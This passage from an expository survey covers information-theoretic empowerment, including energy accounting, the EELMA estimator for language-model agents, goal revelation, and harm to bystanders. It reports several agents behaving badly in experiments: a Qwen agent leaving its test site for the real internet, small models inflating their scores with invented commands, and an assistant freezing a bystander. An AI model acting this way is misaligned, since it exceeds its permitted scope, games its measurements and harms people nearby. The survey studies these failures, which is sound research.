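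The model is deterministic once an episode has begun. One hidden variable, Z, contains the starting state, any unknown details of the laws, and every random event during the episode. For example, a switch that fails 10% of the time is modeled as a deterministic switch with a list, fixed in advance, of which flicks will fail. Csaky shows that any model with finitely many states and a fixed number of steps can be rewritten this way.

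If all of Z is fixed, each action sequence leads to exactly one outcome, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach. The mutual information between the action sequence and the outcome can't exceed the entropy of the outcome, which is at most this logarithm. The agent attains that limit by picking one action sequence for each reachable outcome and using them equally often.

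This is the noise-free formula that Salge and colleagues gave, but here it also covers noisy worlds. The faulty switch has a capacity of 1 bit when the list of failures is fixed, compared with 0.53 bits without the list. As Csaky notes, the formula needs the full context and not just the present physical state. It therefore describes an agent that knows every future fault, as Jiang's extreme boundary did.

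The agent's random choices come from a private seed, which Csaky assumes is independent of Z, just as Klyubin and colleagues assumed their source of randomness was independent of the rest of the system. So the model specifies exactly where the world's uncertainty comes from, but it still treats the agent's choices as coming from outside.

### Knowing, controlling and overwriting

Csaky also proves that prediction and control can come apart completely, in three ways. Ten lamps are enough to illustrate them:

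- A person watches the lamps through the window of a locked building. They learn 10 bits about the lamps and have no control over them.
- A person has a working switch for every lamp but wants to know what is in a locked box. They have 10 bits of empowerment and learn nothing about the box.
- A person turns all the lamps off without looking and predicts that all ten will be off. The prediction is perfect, but they have learned nothing about how the lamps were before.

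An agent that seeks empowerment can go wrong in the case of the locked box. In a small benchmark, the agent could either inspect a hidden 4-bit fact that it needed for its task or take control of an unrelated 8-bit variable. An agent that maximised empowerment chose the 8-bit variable and then had to guess the fact, with a 1 in 16 chance of being right. Csaky's own algorithm, Bridge-Gap Pursuit, found the fact every time. But it rewards progress towards a target that someone has specified, and empowerment has no target, so the result mostly shows how much a specified target helps.

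Overwriting a state requires being able to set it whatever its present value. A switch with fixed positions allows this for a lamp. A push button that reverses the lamp also lets a person reach either state, but only if they know whether the lamp is on. If they can't see the lamp and both states are equally likely, the button gives them 0 bits of empowerment.

The two ways to predict perfectly also require different resources. An agent needs at least 10 bits of memory to know how ten random lamps are set. If it sets all ten itself, it needs actions that can carry 10 bits, but it doesn't need to remember how the lamps were set before.

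One version of the theory builds in the fact that embedded agents are smaller than their worlds. The agent and the rest of the world share a fixed number of bits, so an agent that gains memory leaves fewer for the rest. An agent that knew almost everything about such a world would have to include almost all of it. In the three-bit world, the agent made of the brain and the motor can hold 2 bits, but a random starting state contains 3.

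The theory does not determine which bits belong to the agent. Csaky assumes that the agent can reliably write and keep any bit counted as its own, and calls this an assumption about architecture. A trembling finger is hard to classify because it is part of the body, but the person can't reliably set it. The modeller has to decide, so the figures still depend on the frame as much as before.

### One budget for influence and evidence

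The bridge also limits how much can pass in both directions together. Let B be the full record of what crosses it, with an entropy of at most b bits. If every statistical link between actions and observations runs through B, then

I(A → O) + I(O → A) ≤ b.

Here I(A → O) is the agent's realised influence and I(O → A) is its plasticity. Suppose a cable connecting a robot to its surroundings can carry 10 bits in an episode. If the robot's observations account for 7 bits of what it does, its actions can have at most 3 bits of influence on what it observes. Csaky's ceiling depends on the capacity of the cable, which may be much lower than the ceiling Abel and colleagues derived from the number of symbols each side could use.

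Like theirs, this is a limit on what the agent does and not on what it could do.

The condition about statistical links is hard to check because a shared cause, such as the deal in the poker game, also links the two sides. The budget applies only after someone has ruled out such causes.

### Bits per joule

In the 2005 grid world, an action costs nothing. Real actions take energy, and Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose dividing empowerment by it. (They are the same two researchers who linked Self-AIXI to empowerment.) If c(A) is the energy that an action sequence uses, empowerment per joule is

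max I(A;O) / E[c(A)], over all choices of p(a),

where E[c(A)] is the average energy under those probabilities and O is the last observation.

A score in bits per joule depends on which energy is counted. Suppose a robot arm uses 2 joules for its motor and 8 for its computer to send 1 bit. Its score is 0.5 bits per joule if we count only the motor and 0.1 if we count both. Moving the computing to a data centre and leaving that energy out would bring the score back to 0.5, even though total energy use may not have fallen. By default, Takahashi and Hayashi count all the energy needed for the channel to work, including the controller, sensors and communication. They also ask for a separate account of energy that the robot stores or delivers as useful work, since it isn't lost as heat.

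How idle energy is counted matters just as much. Suppose a robot uses 1 joule per step to stay switched on. At each step it can either wait or spend 1 more joule to press a button that reliably lights a lamp for that step.

| Share of steps with a press | Bits per step | Bits per joule above idling | Bits per joule in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 38% | 0.96 | 2.52 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 4.69 | 0.43 |
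| 1% | 0.08 | 8.08 | 0.08 |

The robot can achieve at most 0.69 bits per joule of total energy. If we count only the energy above idling, the ratio grows without limit as presses become rarer, because waiting uses no extra energy and an observer still learns something from it. Takahashi and Hayashi exclude choices whose expected extra energy is zero, which prevents division by zero but doesn't stop the growth in this example. Their preferred format avoids the problem by reporting the most bits available within a given energy budget. With 0.1 joules above idling, the robot can achieve at most 0.47 bits per step, and with 0.5 joules it can achieve 1.

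The number of bits depends on the sensor's resolution. An arm that can stop anywhere along a one-metre rail has 100 distinguishable positions (6.64 bits) if the sensor reads to the centimetre and 1,000 (9.97 bits) if it reads to the millimetre, although the movement and the energy used are the same. With perfect resolution and no noise, the number would be infinite. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore want anyone comparing two machines to fix the resolution and episode length in advance.

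For scale, they use Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of memory releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, this limits erasure to about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, far more than any existing machine can achieve. For learning, they derive a limit at this scale for a system that reuses its memory, counting the energy for everything it uses. For control, they offer the figure only as a plausible reference point.

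The energy accounting has to include the work of preparing everything the agent uses. If an agent receives memory that is already blank, it can copy information into it with arbitrarily little heat, because someone outside the boundary has already spent the energy to blank it. A robot whose springs someone else has wound would have a similar advantage in control.

Counting energy treats an action as a physical event that uses energy, which the 2005 definition did not do. But the numerator of the ratio is still a maximum over freely chosen actions, and Takahashi and Hayashi say that it measures the body and its surroundings, not the controller. A meter on a working robot measures the energy the robot used, so someone would have to calculate separately how much the ideal choice of actions would have used.

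### Estimating influence from text

A language-model agent acts by writing text, for example to click a link or call a program, and reads the result before its next step. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2026), Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner measure the influence of such agents from records of their behaviour. In their method, EELMA, the action is what the model writes at a step, and the state is a text description of the situation, such as a web page or the position in a game.

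EELMA turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, because the same situation can be worded in many ways, which makes a table of exact texts unworkable. It then trains a network to pick out the later state that followed an action from among states that didn't. The more the action helps the network do this, beyond what the present state already reveals, the higher the estimate in bits.

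Song and colleagues checked this on a grid world with movable boxes and on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the influence directly. With varied wording, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits in the grid world and 0.13 bits in the puzzle, compared with 0.30 and 0.44 bits for counting exact texts.

They then used two more realistic tests. In WebArena, agents carry out tasks on copies of websites, and in τ-bench they handle customer-service requests. A rank correlation of 1 means the agents rank in the same order by influence as by performance, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

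| Test | Relation between estimated influence and performance |
|---|---|
| WebArena: GitLab, Reddit and shop administration | Rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 |
| WebArena: shopping | None visible |
| WebArena, all four together | Rank correlation of 0.39 |
| τ-bench: airline | Same order for all three models |
| τ-bench: retail | Reversed order |
| τ-bench, both together | Rank correlation of 0.71 |

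The correlation is strong in some settings, but only a modest 0.39 over all the WebArena results. That is still higher than the correlations for simpler measures, such as how many different states an agent visited, which ranged from −0.04 to 0.16. The τ-bench figure is based on only six data points. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and o3, are also well behind those of late 2026.

There were two exceptions. On the Reddit tasks, a Qwen model left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its runs. It reached many different pages and had a fairly high score, but it failed its tasks. In the retail test, smaller models made up invalid commands, and the variety of error messages raised their scores. In both cases the models had real influence, but it was much like control over an irrelevant dial.

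In a further test, agents had to find and enter a password before they could administer a shop. Actions that entered valid login details scored an average of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, but this estimate of it can. The method could therefore help flag when an agent gains access to something important, without a list of what to look for.

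### Prompts, tools and memory

EELMA estimates the influence an agent actually has, rather than its capacity, which is the most influence it could have. Song and colleagues call the realised influence effective empowerment, and for the small games they compare it with the capacity computed by the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. When they removed the instruction to reason step by step from the prompt, the score in the grid world fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01. The capacity had not changed, because the game and its legal moves were the same, but the agent had become worse at using those moves.

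In these experiments, the instructions, the memory of earlier steps and the underlying model count as parts of the agent, while websites and tool replies belong to the environment. Csaky divides tools between the two, assigning the form of the query and the choice of tool to the agent, and permissions, rate limits and database access to the environment. On that view, the agent that entered the password changed a condition of its own bridge, just as the person who turned on the breaker did.

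A language-model agent's empowerment depends on whether its memory counts as part of the agent or part of the environment. If the agent is the language model alone, and it can write any one of 1,000 possible notes and read it back later, the notes belong to the environment and the model has 9.97 bits of empowerment without affecting anything else. If the notes count as the agent's memory, those bits disappear. Csaky avoids counting them as control over the world by requiring that influence pass through the world's state before it reaches a sensor, but someone still has to decide whether the notes belong to the agent or the world.

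Language-model agents do make it easier to solve one embedding problem, deciding what to record as an action. This is unclear with Emmy's hand, but the software running a language-model agent already labels which text came from the agent. In this respect, language-model agents resemble Alexei with his controller.

EELMA learns from records of behaviour, in which an action can predict a later state without causing it, because the agent's task can influence both. Suppose an agent presses a button that does nothing whenever its task is to open page B, and then opens the page another way. The press predicts that page B will appear, so an estimate based on single actions would count the press as influence.

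### A robot in the human's channel

An agent that acts without any randomness can still have a positive score if its goal is uncertain. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, by Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, treats a person's goal as a random variable that an observer doesn't know. If the person always acts the same way for a given goal, their actions vary only because the goal varies, so all their realised influence is information about the goal.

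The person shares the environment with a robot, and both act at the same time. To obtain the person's action channel, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues average over what the robot might do:

p(s′|s,a) = Σ π(r|s) P(s′|s,a,r), summed over the robot's actions r.

Here a is the person's action, s and s′ are the current and next states, and π is the robot's policy. The person's empowerment is the capacity of this channel when they can choose each action in response to earlier states and the whole sequence of states is treated as the output.

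Suppose a person and a robot each control one switch of the lamp that lights only when its two switches are in different positions. If the robot leaves its switch alone, the person has 1 bit of control per step. If the robot puts its switch in the other position 10% of the time, without warning, the person has 0.53 bits, and if it chooses at random, the person has none. The wiring and the person's abilities are the same in all three cases. A person who could see the robot's choice in advance would have 1 bit in every case, so averaging over the robot's choices treats them as noise that the person can't foresee.

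This treats the second agent, the robot, as an ordinary part of the environment with a fixed policy, while the person still chooses actions freely, as in the 2005 definition. If we calculate the robot's empowerment instead, the person has the fixed policy. We can't add the two figures together, just as we can't for two people at the same switches.

The calculation also requires the robot's policy to stay fixed while maximizing over everything the person might do. A robot that learns would change its policy when the person's habits changed, which raises the same problem as with the interviewer who could read the guard's code.

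### Influence over things that matter

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a person's ability to reach their goals. They call the information that the series of states gives about the goal "goal revelation", and prove that

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment.

Suppose a person has one of two equally likely goals and reaches it 90% of the time. An observer who assumes that the person got what they wanted is wrong at most 10% of the time, so the states must carry at least 1 − H(0.1), or 0.53 bits, of information about the goal. This sets a floor on empowerment, so people who can reach their goals must have some.

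The reverse is false, so a robot that maximises a person's empowerment could go badly wrong. In one example, the person has four possible goals and three steps. The robot can unlock a board of seven toggles or let the person move towards the goals, but not both.

- With the board, the person can flip one of the seven toggles or none at each step. That gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, or 9 bits, but no goal is within reach.
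- With the goals unlocked, the person can reach any of the four at any of the three steps, or none at all. That gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits, and every goal is attainable.

A robot that maximises empowerment chooses the useless board. It does so even if only final states are counted, because the board can end in 64 states (6 bits) and the goals allow only five (2.32 bits). This is the same failure as Csaky's unrelated 8 bits, except that here another agent suffers the consequences.

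Maximising goal revelation also has a flaw. If someone swaps the controls for the two goals, an observer can still work out from the result which goal the person pursued, so goal revelation is unchanged, but the person never gets what they want. This assumes that the person keeps acting as before, since someone who noticed the swap could correct for it, as with a lamp wired backwards.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each to see how often empowerment and goal revelation disagree without a contrived example. Every outcome was a possible goal, and no controls were swapped. The same state scored highest on both measures in only 57.8% of the environments.

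### Bystanders

A robot that can change one person's empowerment can also change a neighbour's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that helps a user while a bystander pursues its own goals in the same 5 by 5 grid. The assistant could move boxes that blocked the way. They compared the bystander's realised influence over three steps with its influence when the assistant acted at random.

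They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's realised influence or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's influence | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
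| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal and froze the bystander to stop them. The other assistant assumed that the bystander moves at random when it calculated the user's influence, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander. Both assistants had the same powers, so the difference in their behavior comes from their objectives.

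The rates near 50% are harder to interpret. The paper counts any drop in the bystander's influence, so an assistant whose effect on the bystander was good as often as bad would also score about 50%. The drop is also measured relative to a random assistant. In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, which the trained assistant leaves in place. A random assistant would sometimes move the box, so the bystander counts as having lost influence, even though it would have lost none compared with having no assistant.

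In the simulation, the assistant is part of the bystander's world, so the bystander's control depends on the assistant as well as the bystander. But the user and the bystander follow fixed policies and never learn to work around the assistant, as real people probably would.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's influence. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the new one increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals.
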